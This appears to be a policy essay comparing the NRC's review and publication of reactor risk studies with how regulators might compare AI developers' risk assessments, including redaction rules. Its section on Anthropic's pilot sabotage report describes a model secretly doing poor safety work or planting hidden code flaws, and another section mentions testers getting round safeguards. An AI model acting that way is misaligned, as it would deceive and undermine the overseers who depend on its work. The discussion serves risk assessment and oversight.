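By the mid-1990s the NRC had all 75 submittals, and its staff had to decide whether to accept each study and then work out what the studies showed together. They published the comparison as NUREG-1560 (NUREG is the agency's label for its technical reports), in draft in November 1996 and in final form in December 1997. According to the draft's foreword, the project began with an internal NRC memorandum of May 1993. This request for a "world-class document" that would show, among other things, how the programme had made reactors safer presupposed that the programme had worked.

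### How the NRC reviewed each study

Outside contractors did the basic review, according to *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* (Taylor 1996), a paper the NRC's executive director wrote for its commissioners. They checked whether each study's information was complete and its results reasonable for the plant's design and operating history. A Senior Review Board of NRC staff and consultants, all experts in PRA, audited the contractors' work. The NRC then told the operator whether the study had met the intent of the 1988 letter, and enclosed the contractors' report.

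The reviewers checked whether the operator's method could have found the plant's weaknesses, but they did not verify the numbers. A study could pass with a core damage frequency that was wrong by a factor of three, as long as the analysts had looked for weaknesses in the right places. The reviewers worked mainly from the submitted reports, so they could notice a missing type of accident more easily than a wrong failure rate in a fault tree the operator had kept on file.

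Some studies failed even this limited review. By March 1996 the staff had completed 45 reviews and had been unable to accept the studies of three Illinois plants, Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion. Seven weeks later Taylor (1996), in *Status of the Integration Plan for Closure of Severe Accident Issues*, reported eight more that the staff could not accept, bringing the total to eleven of the 75, or about one in seven. The operators were sending in modified studies, which the staff expected to finish reviewing by December. The draft comparison report came out before then, and in it the NRC noted that it was still waiting for revised studies of two other Illinois plants, Byron and Braidwood.

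The later studies of earthquakes, fires and other external events got less attention because Congress had cut the agency's budget. According to Taylor, the staff decided to screen the remaining 51 submissions for quality, completeness and how they dealt with a list of known safety issues. Only studies with poor documentation or technical flaws would be examined more closely.

The NRC published its comparison of the external-events studies in 2002 as NUREG-1742. The staff found that fires and earthquakes could contribute as much to core damage frequency as internal failures, and at some plants more. But they had fewer frequency estimates to compare, because only 28 of 75 submittals, covering 41 of 110 units, used a PRA for earthquakes. Most of the others used the simpler method, which doesn't estimate frequency.

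### Separating plants from assumptions

To compare the internal-events studies, the staff sorted every plant's accident sequences into the same nine classes. These included station blackout (the loss of both outside power and emergency generators) and the loss-of-coolant accident, in which cooling water escapes through a broken pipe or a leaking seal. If an operator had used different categories, the staff reassigned the frequencies of the individual combinations of failures to these classes. They also put the results into a searchable database.

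Next the staff grouped similar plants. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor itself, while a pressurised-water reactor keeps its water under pressure and uses it to boil a separate supply. The staff divided the boiling-water reactors into three groups by design generation and the pressurised-water reactors into five by manufacturer and layout. To study what would happen after core damage, they instead grouped plants by five types of containment. Within each group they calculated averages and looked for plants far from the rest. They warned that an outlier was not necessarily less safe.

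The hardest part was explaining why results differed between plants. For each plant, the staff listed the features and assumptions that had most influenced the result. Besides the factors the operator had chosen to mention, they looked for others that had mattered in earlier PRAs. Finally, they asked whether each finding applied to a whole group of plants or only one.

Taylor gave examples from a group of 21 boiling-water reactors. In a station blackout, these plants depend on batteries to control the pumps that still work. The batteries would last two hours at the Brunswick plant and 14 at Pilgrim, and plants with more than four hours of battery life had much lower blackout frequencies. Battery life was a real difference between plants, but Susquehanna's emergency generators appeared unusually reliable because the analysts had left out common-cause failures.

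Some differences between plants reflected both a real advantage and an omission in the studies. The oldest boiling-water reactors have isolation condensers, which cool the reactor without a pump. These appeared more reliable than the steam-driven pumps that replaced them in later designs, partly because the pumps can fail in more ways. But Camp, Dingman and colleagues, in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, pointed out that some owners of older plants had generally ignored leaks from certain pump seals, even though these leaks would make the condensers useless. The staff could explain this kind of discrepancy, but their charts still showed the frequencies the operators had reported.

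### What the comparison showed

Camp and colleagues, from the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories and a contractor, found that many different accident sequences contributed to core damage frequency at most plants. With a few exceptions, the frequencies for boiling-water reactors were within a factor of ten of one another, although one plant with two units was far below the rest. Boiling-water reactors averaged lower frequencies than pressurised-water reactors because they have more ways to pump in water and their operators can more easily lower the pressure so that weaker pumps will work.

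However, the core damage frequencies of the two types overlapped considerably. Among pressurised-water reactors, the frequencies generally varied more within each designer's group than between groups, so a reader could infer little about a reactor's frequency from its designer alone.

Much of the variation came from support systems, which supply cooling water, electricity, ventilation and compressed air to the equipment that protects the core. These systems differed more from plant to plant than a reactor's basic design would suggest. If one cooling-water system serves several emergency pumps, losing it disables them all. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, the analysts found that losing ventilation in the rooms with electrical switches could eventually cut power to the plant and leave it with no way to remove heat.

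Estimates of human error also varied for similar tasks. After a large leak, a pressurised-water reactor first draws cooling water from a tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps must switch to the water that has collected on the containment floor. At Haddam Neck in Connecticut, the analysts thought the operators had little time to do this and gave them a high probability of failing. At the Summer plant in South Carolina, where the switch is partly automatic, the analysts assumed that nobody would complete it by hand if the automatic signal failed. The estimates therefore reflected both real differences between the plants and a pessimistic assumption by the Summer analysts.

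The NRC plotted the error probabilities for several such tasks, including lowering the reactor's pressure and starting a backup shutdown system. Camp and colleagues concluded that differences in modelling human error caused most of the variation among boiling-water reactors in one class of accident, in which the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. This seriously weakens comparisons, because one operator's crew can look better than another's only because its analyst was more optimistic.

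### Five hundred improvements

The operators identified more than 500 possible improvements. Many of those at boiling-water reactors dealt with station blackouts, while many at pressurised-water reactors dealt with losses of power or with the seals on the main coolant pumps, which can leak if they overheat. The NRC recorded how many of these improvements the operators had already made when they submitted their studies.

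| Reactor type and kind of improvement | Share of all improvements for that type | Already made | Already made and counted in the study's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water: procedures and operation | About 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Boiling-water: design and equipment | About 50% | 65% | 25% |
| Boiling-water: maintenance | Few | 50% | 10% |
| Pressurised-water: procedures and operation | About 50% | 35% | 25% |
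| Pressurised-water: design and equipment | About 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Pressurised-water: maintenance | Few | 60% | 45% |

Some of the changes were simple. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, the analysts realised that a flood in the turbine building could burst through doors into rooms with safety equipment, so the owner decided to change the direction the doors opened. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, maintenance on a single steam valve had put two emergency pumps out of action. The owner added valves so workers could service one pump while the other stayed available. Other operators bought portable fans or generators, or wrote procedures for making batteries last longer. A few installed new diesel generators.

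The NRC generally did not calculate how much the improvements reduced risk, but some operators made their own estimates:

- At Hope Creek, a new procedure for cooling the switch rooms cut the plant's core damage frequency by a factor of about 100.
- At LaSalle in Illinois, a revised procedure and extra training for an electrical fault cut its share of core damage frequency from about 20 percent to 1 percent.
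- At Arkansas Nuclear One's first unit, an extra diesel generator was expected to cut the frequency by 23 percent and more battery capacity by 14 percent.

These estimates came from the same models used to find the problems. If the Hope Creek analysts had overestimated how often ventilation fails, they would also have overestimated the benefit of fixing it.

Operators also disagreed about the value of similar changes. The NRC had asked owners of one type of boiling-water reactor to install a strong pipe for venting steam from the containment. Analysts at FitzPatrick in New York calculated that venting cut core damage frequency by a factor of 14, while those at Millstone 1 in Connecticut calculated that the new pipe would cut it by less than 1 percent. The results differed partly because Millstone already had a weaker vent path, and its analysts estimated only the additional benefit of the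 new pipe. The NRC could not tell how much of the FitzPatrick benefit an ordinary vent would have provided.

At first, the NRC relied on operators to report what they had done. In October 1997, Callan told the commissioners in *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan* that staff would check whether operators had taken the actions they had described. Staff were also preparing to audit improvements that operators had counted in their results. They would look more closely at the plants with the highest accident frequencies to see whether the NRC should order changes.

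By then, many of the studies were out of date. The NRC had used them to brief its inspectors on individual plants, but it stopped doing so and told inspectors to use the operators' current PRAs when available.

### The argument from twin plants

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the numbers were too unreliable for the NRC to use in relaxing safety requirements. In *Failing the Grade* (2000), he compared studies of plants that should have had similar results.

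| Plants compared | What they share | Difference in the studies |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | The same blueprints and materials; different owners | Core damage from flooding in one room was 10 times as likely at Callaway; core damage from a small pipe break was 20 times as likely |
| Indian Point 3 and Indian Point 2 | Designer, site and era; different owners | Total core damage frequency was 27 percent higher at unit 3; one type of leak was 89 percent more likely |
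| Watts Bar and Sequoyah | Designer, type of containment and owner | Core damage was about 8.8 times as likely at Watts Bar at first, and 2.1 times after its owner revised the study |

Callaway and Wolf Creek provide the strongest evidence. At both plants, the flooded room is numbered 3101 and contains electrical equipment. Callaway's study rated the flood as the most likely cause of core damage, while Wolf Creek's rated it 10 times less likely to damage the core. Procedures alone probably don't explain that gap, though they may have differed between the plants, and the danger from a flood depends partly on how quickly somebody stops it. Lochbaum attributed the gap to different methods and assumptions but did not identify which ones.

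Indian Point is weaker evidence. Two teams working for different owners used different methods and got totals within 27 percent of each other, which is close for this kind of analysis. The owner of unit 3 had already addressed the comparison in its own study, saying that the different methods made a detailed comparison difficult and that the overall frequencies were basically similar, despite significant differences in the details.

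Lochbaum's summary put the original accident frequency at Watts Bar at about 13 times Sequoyah's, but the figures in his text, one accident in 3,030 years for Watts Bar and one in 26,525 for Sequoyah, give a ratio of 8.8. He took the Watts Bar figures from a 1994 document and the Sequoyah figure from one dated 1998, so some of the gap may reflect changes in the intervening years. He was more concerned that the owner later revised the Watts Bar estimate to one accident in 12,500 years, which met the NRC's goal of no more than one in 10,000. Lochbaum suspected that the owner had adjusted its assumptions until the plant passed. An owner might also have good reasons to correct a pessimistic first estimate. Outsiders cannot tell which happened unless they can see what changed and why.

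The NRC's advisory committee agreed with the critic Lochbaum that quality standards were needed. Camp and colleagues had interpreted the variation more favourably, as confirmation that each plant's particular features matter. That explanation is reasonable for plants with different support systems, but much less so for twins.

But Lochbaum went too far when he argued that the studies gave no meaningful insight into which risks mattered most within a plant. The doors at Kewaunee were a weakness no matter how often floods occurred. His comparisons cast much more doubt on rankings of plants than on the search for weak points.

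### Did the programme make plants safer?

In a later presentation, the NRC reported that the average core damage frequency, counting only internal events, had fallen substantially since the IPEs. It suggested that the station blackout rule and wider use of risk information may have contributed. The slides also listed better PRA tools, which can lower an estimate without any change to the plant.

The industry has made a broader claim. In June 2001 its lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent the NRC's chairman a paper from the industry's research institute, EPRI. According to the NRC's summary, the paper appears to promote the idea that better performance was directly linked to the use of risk information. *US / Nuclear Industry Performance At Highest Levels Ever, Says NEI* (Dalton, 2020) reported that by 2020 the Nuclear Energy Institute was crediting several causes, including the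 companies' own safety culture, a strong regulator, an industry body that promotes good practice and the regulator's focus on risk.

None of this isolates the effect of the 1988 letter. Every operator did a study, which left no American plants for comparison, and the blackout rule took effect during the same years. The individual repairs are better evidence than the national average, because in cases such as Hope Creek the analysts found a specific weakness and the operator then dealt with it. The programme very probably made many plants safer, but nobody has shown by how much.

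### Who could compare AI developers' assessments

An organisation writing an AI version of NUREG-1560 would need to see the developers' assessments and be free to publish what it learned. At the end of 2026, several organisations have part of what they would need.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it may publish | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Serious incident reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use, as well as public documents | A yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and combined | Nothing yet; the duty begins on 1 January 2027 |
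| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Information that large developers must file under the RAISE Act | A yearly report | Nothing yet; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Full safety frameworks and model reports from companies that follow the Code of Practice; further documents on request | Findings that do not reveal trade secrets or other confidential information | No comparison of the model reports |
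| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers let it test, often before release | Test results, subject to its agreements with developers | A report on trends across more than 30 models (December 2025) |
| Independent scorecards | Public documents and companies' answers to questionnaires | Anything they can lawfully obtain | Several rounds of grades |

California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to summarise incidents but not to compare risk assessments, so its summary will be of limited use for this purpose. The summaries that developers send the office about their internal use of models are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must also omit from its own summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Its staff could learn a lot by comparing the developers' confidential summaries, but the law does not require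 them to share what they learn.

New York has more freedom to produce a report closer to the NRC's. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she announced that the new office would assess large developers and report every year. The office can also make rules, and could use them to ask every developer for the same information. The value of its reports will depend on whether it hires people who can judge a technical assessment, since the department that houses it mainly supervises banks and insurers.

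The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in the best position to write such a report. Companies that follow the Code of Practice send it the full reports on their most capable models, including material they remove from any public version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The Office can also request documents from companies that did not sign, and it can test models itself. No law requires it to publish common weaknesses, the range of methods in use, or a list of good practices, but it could do so while meeting its duty to protect confidential information.

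The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has come closest to a comparison in practice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combined results from two years of testing, mostly without naming models. For example, its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute's own staff carry out the tests, which avoids much of the problem with the twin plants, where each owner's analysts made their own choices. But the institute has no legal power to demand access. It also tests only capabilities and safeguards, and does not review a developer's estimate of the whole risk.

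Scorecards, by contrast, can name companies freely but draw on little confidential information. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies on topics such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies got more than a C+. SaferAI also rates companies' risk management. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares safety frameworks without grading them, which is closer to what the NRC did. A grade is easy for the press to report, but it combines a company's promises, openness and results, so a developer that publishes a poor assessment may score better than one that keeps a good one private.

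### What a reader could learn from five to ten submittals

Perhaps five to ten companies would have to take part in a first round. The NRC could average the estimates for 21 similar reactors and ask why one was different. A reader would learn very little from an average across seven AI developers with different models, customers and safeguards, so the regulator would have to compare the individual estimates step by step.

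Suppose the regulator had not supplied any common values for the attack on a power grid in the previous section. Developer A estimates the risk from its model at 2.7 blackouts in 10,000 years. Developer C estimates the risk from its model at 5.4 in a million years, which is 50 times lower. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Developer A | Developer C | Ratio | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
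| Capable groups that try, per year | 6 | 3 | 2 | C checks its customers' identities more strictly |
| Chance that the model helps | 0.15 | 0.03 | 5 | A's testers had four weeks, C's had three days |
| Chance that the group reaches the control network | 0.03 | 0.006 | 5 | Different guesses about the same power companies |
| Chance of a long blackout after that | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | None |

Only the factor of 2 clearly reflects something that Developer C does better. Using a common value for the power companies would reduce the gap from 50 to 10. C's lower estimate of the chance that the model helps may reflect stronger safeguards, or its testers may have run out of time. If one outside team spent four weeks on each model and succeeded 15 percent of the time with A's and 10 percent with C's, the gap would shrink further, to 3. Readers would then know that C's lower figure came mostly from assumptions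 and short tests, but that its identity checks might be worth copying.

The regulator could also create its own equivalent of twin plants by asking two developers to assess the same openly available model in the same scenario. Because the model would be the same, any difference between their answers would come from the analysts. If the answers differed by a factor of 20, as with Callaway and Wolf Creek, readers would have reason to ignore smaller gaps between the companies' own submittals. This exercise would take little work compared with a full study. The NRC never had an equivalent, because it could not ask two owners to analyse one plant.

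A small number of submittals would make anonymity difficult. If a report said that one developer out of seven let anyone download its model and had not studied what happens when users remove the safeguards, most people in the industry could guess which company that was. An author who had promised anonymity would have to leave out such details, which often explain a result. NUREG-1560 was useful partly because the NRC named the plants.

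But a regulator with seven studies could examine each one far more thoroughly than the NRC's contractors examined 75. It could read the underlying analysis, interview the people who wrote it and repeat the tests that most influenced the result. The reviewers could then judge whether a developer's numbers were sound, as well as whether its method could have found the main weaknesses.

The most useful part of the report might be a list of improvements. The reactor operators identified about seven per submittal, so ten developers working at the same rate would produce about 70. Some would be worth copying even if nobody trusted the estimates behind them. For example, if one developer found that a single software fault could switch off both its account monitoring and its filters, every other company would have a good reason to check for the same fault.

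## Publishing the results, and withdrawing them

Publishing a warning that one software fault could disable both monitoring and filters would also help people who wanted to misuse the models. The NRC faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then anyone could read the reactor submittals, which described the failures most likely to melt each plant's core.

### Public but out of date

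The NRC kept the submittals in its Public Document Room. In 2000 Lochbaum, the engineer who compared the twin plants, complained that the submittals were readily available but out of date. Operators had since modified their plants and revised their studies to match, but few had sent the new versions to the NRC. The agency had already told its inspectors to use the operators' current PRAs, so inspectors and the public were reading different studies.

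Freedom-of-information law did not solve this, because it covers only documents that an agency holds. NRC's *Final response to FOIA request for plant PRA* (2020) noted that the utility had never filed its PRA.

The industry published averages instead of plant-specific results. EPRI, a research institute, reported in a June 2001 paper that average core damage frequency had fallen nearly threefold since 1992. It compiled this figure from individual plants' PRAs but did not show their results, so readers could not tell whether some plants had become worse. Markley (2001), in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, told the NRC's advisory committee that the industry did not seem to have addressed the continuing call for plant-specific results.

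### The reversal after September 2001

Within a month of the attacks, the NRC was removing documents from its website and from ADAMS, its online library. Plant information books and emergency plans were among the first removed. NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), a notice to staff, admitted that people could still find these on paper or microfiche around the country, but said the agency would no longer make them "conveniently available". Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) reported that the agency removed more than 1,000 documents. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group, accepted the removal of genuine security information but argued that the rest was more useful to the public than to terrorists.

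In 2002, the NRC issued guidance telling staff to limit the release of plant-specific information that "would clearly aid in planning an assault on a facility". Its *Criteria to Be Used When Deciding Whether to Withhold Information* listed IPE material as a possible example. Staff could still release a study that would not clearly help an attacker, but they read the guidance broadly. *Guidance on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information* (Richards, 2004) reports that they took it to cover updated PRAs, computer models and their results, and the documents supporting many licensing decisions.

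The withdrawal was also incomplete. Staff were not required to search systematically through what was already widely available in ADAMS. In April 2002, the month staff finished the guidance, the NRC published *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), its comparison of the earthquake, fire and flood studies. The NRC noted there that operators had not considered sabotage or terrorism, but a study of accidental failures can still help someone cause them on purpose.

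In July 2003 the NRC's staff proposed to exempt general risk insights, meaning those unrelated to security or to a plant's condition at the time. Two of the three commissioners, Chairman Nils Diaz and Commissioner Edward McGaffigan, rejected the proposal the following year. In their comments on Travers (2003), in *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*, they asked for a standard that would let staff withhold more, as other federal agencies had recently done. McGaffigan was convinced that the NRC was still releasing sensitive details of emergency response, partly because Lochbaum, a critic who read the library closely, had sent staff several examples that the agency had missed.

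The third commissioner, Jeffrey Merrifield, would have kept the looser standard. In his comments on the same Travers memo, he warned that the NRC might now withhold some licensing and emergency-planning documents entirely.

On 25 October 2004, the NRC closed ADAMS, its document library, to the public for a second time after television reports about sensitive material in it. In Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004), a spokesman said the new standard was to withhold anything that "could conceivably be useful to a terrorist". Almost any accurate description of a plant would meet that test. The commissioners approved a narrower written policy two weeks later.

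### The 2004 test

The NRC's executive director, Reyes (2004), set out the policy in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (SECY-04-0191). The test was whether information "could reasonably be expected to be useful to potential adversaries". Staff were to consider the possible attacks, the harm these could do, the plant's separate security measures, whether the information was available elsewhere, and whether other people who held it would keep it secret.

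This test kept fewer risk studies secret than the 2002 one, even though it made withholding easier to justify, because Reyes asked what an attacker would gain beyond what was already public. A list of a plant's important safety systems was in the open literature, and Reyes thought that numbers ranking those systems could not reasonably be expected to help an attacker. The case for withholding the specific combinations of failures that lead to core damage was stronger, but these were also public, so the staff did not plan to withhold them.

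The argument is slightly circular, since the NRC itself had helped make this information public in the 1990s. An AI developer publishing an analysis for the first time could not rely on this argument.

Under the policy, staff would withhold detailed computer models, descriptions of uncorrected weaknesses, and drawings that showed equipment, doors and stairways inside buildings. If a document showed that important safety equipment was out of service, they would usually delay its release until it no longer described the plant's current condition. *Withholding Criteria*, a later NRC presentation, listed IPEs among the documents the agency would release "w/ caution".

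The ventilation problem at Hope Creek shows why the timing of publication matters. Before the operator wrote a new procedure, an attacker could have learned from a description of the problem that disabling some fans could eventually stop the plant from cooling its core. Other operators could have learned from it that they should check their own switch rooms. Once the procedure was in place, the description was much less useful to an attacker but just as useful to other operators, and critics could ask whether the plant's staff had practised the procedure.

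Fences, guards and alarms also protect a reactor's equipment, so an attacker who knows which pump matters still has to reach it. Reyes pointed out that at other kinds of facility the engineering barriers may also be the main security, in which case protecting information about them may matter more. AI models offered to the public are closer to those facilities. Anyone with an account can try to get past a filter, and may need only a precise description of its weakness to succeed.

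### What is public now, and what stayed hidden

The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a web page last updated in January 2023, still gave the 2004 policy as the agency's guidance for reactors. The agency digitised more than a million older documents between July 2019 and December 2020, according to its *ADAMS Public Documents* page. At least some complete submittals are online. For example, the catalogue entry *Forwards "IPE," in response to GL 88-20* (2020) leads to a 687-page study from February 1993.

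The NRC reserves the right to withdraw public records that may contain sensitive information, but it cannot recall every copy. In a response on document access, the NRC (2006) said that former local document collections still held a small amount of material that met its new criteria for withholding. It thought this material would be of little use to attackers, partly because it was old.

The public still cannot routinely read the operators' current PRAs, and the regulator sometimes keeps no copy of what it reads. Under one audit plan, NRC staff would read an operator's documents through the company's web portal without retaining any of them. The agency would publish only a summary of the audit and a list of the items examined.

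The NRC has published more about a plant it does not name. It carried out a full Level 3 PRA for a two-unit "reference plant", using information that a real plant's operator volunteered. Readers can examine the method in detail but cannot use the study to question a particular company.

The NRC's handling of fire protection documents shows how a cautious default can hide harmless material. Under the 2004 policy, staff initially marked these documents as nonpublic and reviewed them only when somebody asked, although Reyes expected most not to be sensitive. *Senseless Deprivation* (Lochbaum, 2014) explained that nobody knew what to request because the documents did not appear in searches of the library. After Lochbaum learned of the practice and filed requests for every operating plant, the NRC released hundreds of documents in October 2014, and Lochbaum found no redactions in them.

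They included a June 2006 application from the Oconee plant to change the fire protection requirements in its licences. The NRC publicly approved it in February 2008, while the application was still hidden. Outsiders had therefore lost a practical chance to comment on it or contest it.

Part of the problem was that staff screened whole documents. Cyr and Reyes (2005), in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, explained that a single sensitive passage could keep a document out of the library. When someone filed a freedom-of-information request, however, staff had to review the document line by line and release everything that was not exempt. Line-by-line review is slower, but it allows the harmless parts of a document to be released even when one passage must be withheld.

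### Who decides what AI developers can redact

SB 53 follows the line-by-line approach. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

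These rules let the company decide first what to withhold. Reactor operators could ask the NRC to withhold information, but the agency decided. In California, readers have no procedure for contesting a redaction, and only the attorney general can sue over a violation. A developer could describe an embarrassing test result as a trade secret, and people outside the company might not see enough to object.

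The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained one possible remedy. It gave state officials the right to see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the full documents, but companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not require the company to explain what it has removed.

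The two approaches would work well together. The regulator would receive the full text, as in Europe, and the public version would show where text had been omitted and why, as in California.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025 Anthropic published a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that its safety framework would require for more capable models. The report assessed "sabotage risk", the chance that a model acting on its own, and against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover deliberate misuse by people. It focused on Claude Opus 4 but was meant to assess the risk from all the models Anthropic had deployed that summer.

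Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible, because it was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that the model could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without being caught. The report then considered specific routes to harm, such as deliberately poor work on safety research or hidden flaws in code that a later model could exploit.

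A nuclear analyst would recognise the routes as accident sequences. But "very low" is not a frequency, so readers cannot compare it with another developer's estimate. The two general reasons support the conclusion for most of the routes, so if tests had failed to detect a dangerous goal, several arguments would weaken together, as in a common-cause failure.

Anthropic withheld some passages that could help people misuse models or that described sensitive parts of its technical systems. METR, the research group that compares safety frameworks, read an unredacted version and discussed the redactions in its own published review. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team also reviewed the report. Both reviewers agreed with the overall assessment of risk but disagreed with parts of the argument and pointed out gaps in the evidence.

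Publishing these reviews was an improvement on a company vouching for itself. The reviews let readers see that informed people had doubts about the argument even though they accepted its conclusion. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. An unredacted report also corresponds only to the first of the NRC's two tiers, so a reviewer cannot reproduce the tests from it.

The report was also partly out of date when it appeared, because Anthropic had settled its basic assessment in the summer and then released a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September. Reactor submittals took years to become this outdated. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, outside reviewers with full or minimally redacted access.

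### What is safe to publish

The NRC's distinctions suggest a starting point for AI, although some subjects need more caution.

| Part of a risk study | The NRC's 2004 approach | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, method and conclusions | Mostly release | Publish, including what the study left out |
| Which safeguards matter most | Release | Usually publish; withhold if the ranking would guide an attacker |
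| Exact location or design of safeguards | Withhold detailed layouts | Withhold filter settings, monitoring rules and network details |
| Known weaknesses | Withhold until corrected | Publish a general description after the fix; withhold working attack steps |
| Detailed models and test material | Withhold computer models | Share with the regulator and outside reviewers |

Reviewers' objections should normally be public too. A reviewer can say that the testers had too little time, or that a conclusion depends on a single test, without describing an attack. If an objection concerns a specific way to bypass a filter, the developer can publish the objection's subject and seriousness and give the details to the regulator.

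Biological weapons are the clearest exception to openness about rankings. Stating that one laboratory step stops most attempts would help readers understand a developer's estimate, but a would-be attacker might also learn where to seek help. For a cyberattack, naming the separation of office computers from control networks as a safeguard reveals very little, because the advice is already so familiar.

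The rule about corrected weaknesses is also harder to apply to AI developers. A plant operator can repair a valve and check it, but a developer may block the prompts its testers used while a slightly different version of the attack still works. If the developer has let people download the model, it cannot recall the old copies. The same attack may also work on a competitor's model, so the regulator should warn other developers privately before anyone publishes a description.

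### Whether a summary is enough

Lochbaum's comparison of Callaway and Wolf Creek helps show how much detail outsiders need. The submittals gave results for individual accident sequences at named plants, which was enough for Lochbaum to find the tenfold gap in flood risk and question it. Explaining the gap would probably have required the underlying analyses.

A summary that says only "the risk is low" would not have given readers enough information even to ask the question. Developer A, the invented company whose model might help attack a power grid, estimated 2.7 blackouts in 10,000 years, with a probability of 0.15 that the model would give the help an attacker needed. If its next report lowered that probability to 0.05 and changed nothing else, the estimate would fall to 0.9 blackouts in 10,000 years.

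If A publishes only the two totals, readers will see an improvement but will not know what caused it. If A publishes each step, they can ask whether its filters got better or its testers had less time. If A also states that both teams had four weeks, readers will have less reason to think that testing time explains the improvement. An attacker could not learn from any of these figures how to get past the filters.

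In the transparency report that SB 53 requires, a company must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to include the estimate for each step, the reasons for changes since the last report, or the evaluators' opinions. A company could therefore comply without giving readers enough information to tell a sound assessment from a poor one.

Part of the analysis will always have to stay confidential, so an independent reviewer has to read it on everyone else's behalf. The reviewer could publish a short signed statement saying what the developer had shown them, whether the redacted material supported the public conclusion, and where they disagreed. The statement would be worth more if the regulator chose the reviewer and the developer could not veto the text. It could not replace the published figures, because outsiders would still need them to notice questions the reviewer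 had not asked.

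## The right to contest a risk study in a formal proceeding

Lochbaum could publish his comparison of Callaway and Wolf Creek, but neither plant's owner had to explain the tenfold gap to him. In a licensing case, however, an outsider who raises a well-supported objection can intervene, which means becoming a party to the case. The applicant must then answer the objection with evidence before a panel of judges. Outsiders can intervene only in certain NRC decisions, which do not include accepting a risk study.

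### How an outsider gets a hearing

The right comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, under *Hearings and judicial review* in the U.S. Code. In any proceeding to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence, the NRC must hold a hearing if a person "whose interest may be affected" requests one, and must admit that person as a party. But the agency may also require the person to meet other conditions. Campaigners challenged these in court and lost, according to a law journal's summary of the ruling, ELR's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974).

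Those conditions are now in 10 CFR 2.309, and NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions* contains an older version. The outsider needs standing and at least one admissible "contention", or specific objection. To have standing, the outsider must face a concrete harm that the licence could cause and a hearing could prevent. When a company applies to build or run a reactor, the NRC generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles have standing.

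Contentions are harder. Suppose the owner of the imaginary plant with two emergency generators asks to amend its licence so that it can test them less often. It expects each generator's failure probability to rise from 0.02 to 0.025. If the failures were independent, core damage frequency would rise by

0.03 × (0.025² − 0.02²) × 0.1 = 0.000000675 per year,

or about 0.7 in a million. NRC guidance treats an increase below one in a million as very small. But the owner has left out common-cause failures. If these remain at 8 percent of each generator's failures, their probability rises from 0.0016 to 0.002, which adds 1.2 in a million. The total increase is then about 1.9 in a million, almost double the guideline. The NRC could still approve the change, because the plant's overall frequency is low, but it would have to look more carefully. A neighbour who spotted the omission could meet all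 six tests.

| What a contention needs | The neighbour's objection |
|---|---|
| A specific issue | The application understates the increase in core damage frequency |
| A brief explanation | It omits common-cause failures |
| A place within the scope of the case | The case is about how often to test the generators |
| Relevance to a finding the NRC must make | The corrected figure is above the guideline |
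| Supporting facts or expert opinion | A reliability engineer's statement and published failure data |
| A genuine dispute with the applicant | A reference to the page with the 0.7 figure |

A complaint that PRAs are unreliable in general would fail. The NRC adopted the stricter requirements for evidence and a genuine dispute in August 1989, the same month it published its final guidance for the IPEs. According to an NRC history, hearings had grown longer after Three Mile Island and the agency wanted to prevent "intervention abuses". The same history says the NRC can still admit people who lack standing if they are likely to contribute something useful.

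A licensing board, usually one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the admitted contentions. Both sides must disclose relevant documents, and the board can issue a protective order that lets the intervenor's experts read confidential material but bars them from sharing it. The loser can ask the NRC's commissioners to review the decision. After that, the case goes to a federal court of appeals, which, according to a Justice Department brief, has exclusive jurisdiction over the agency's final licensing orders.

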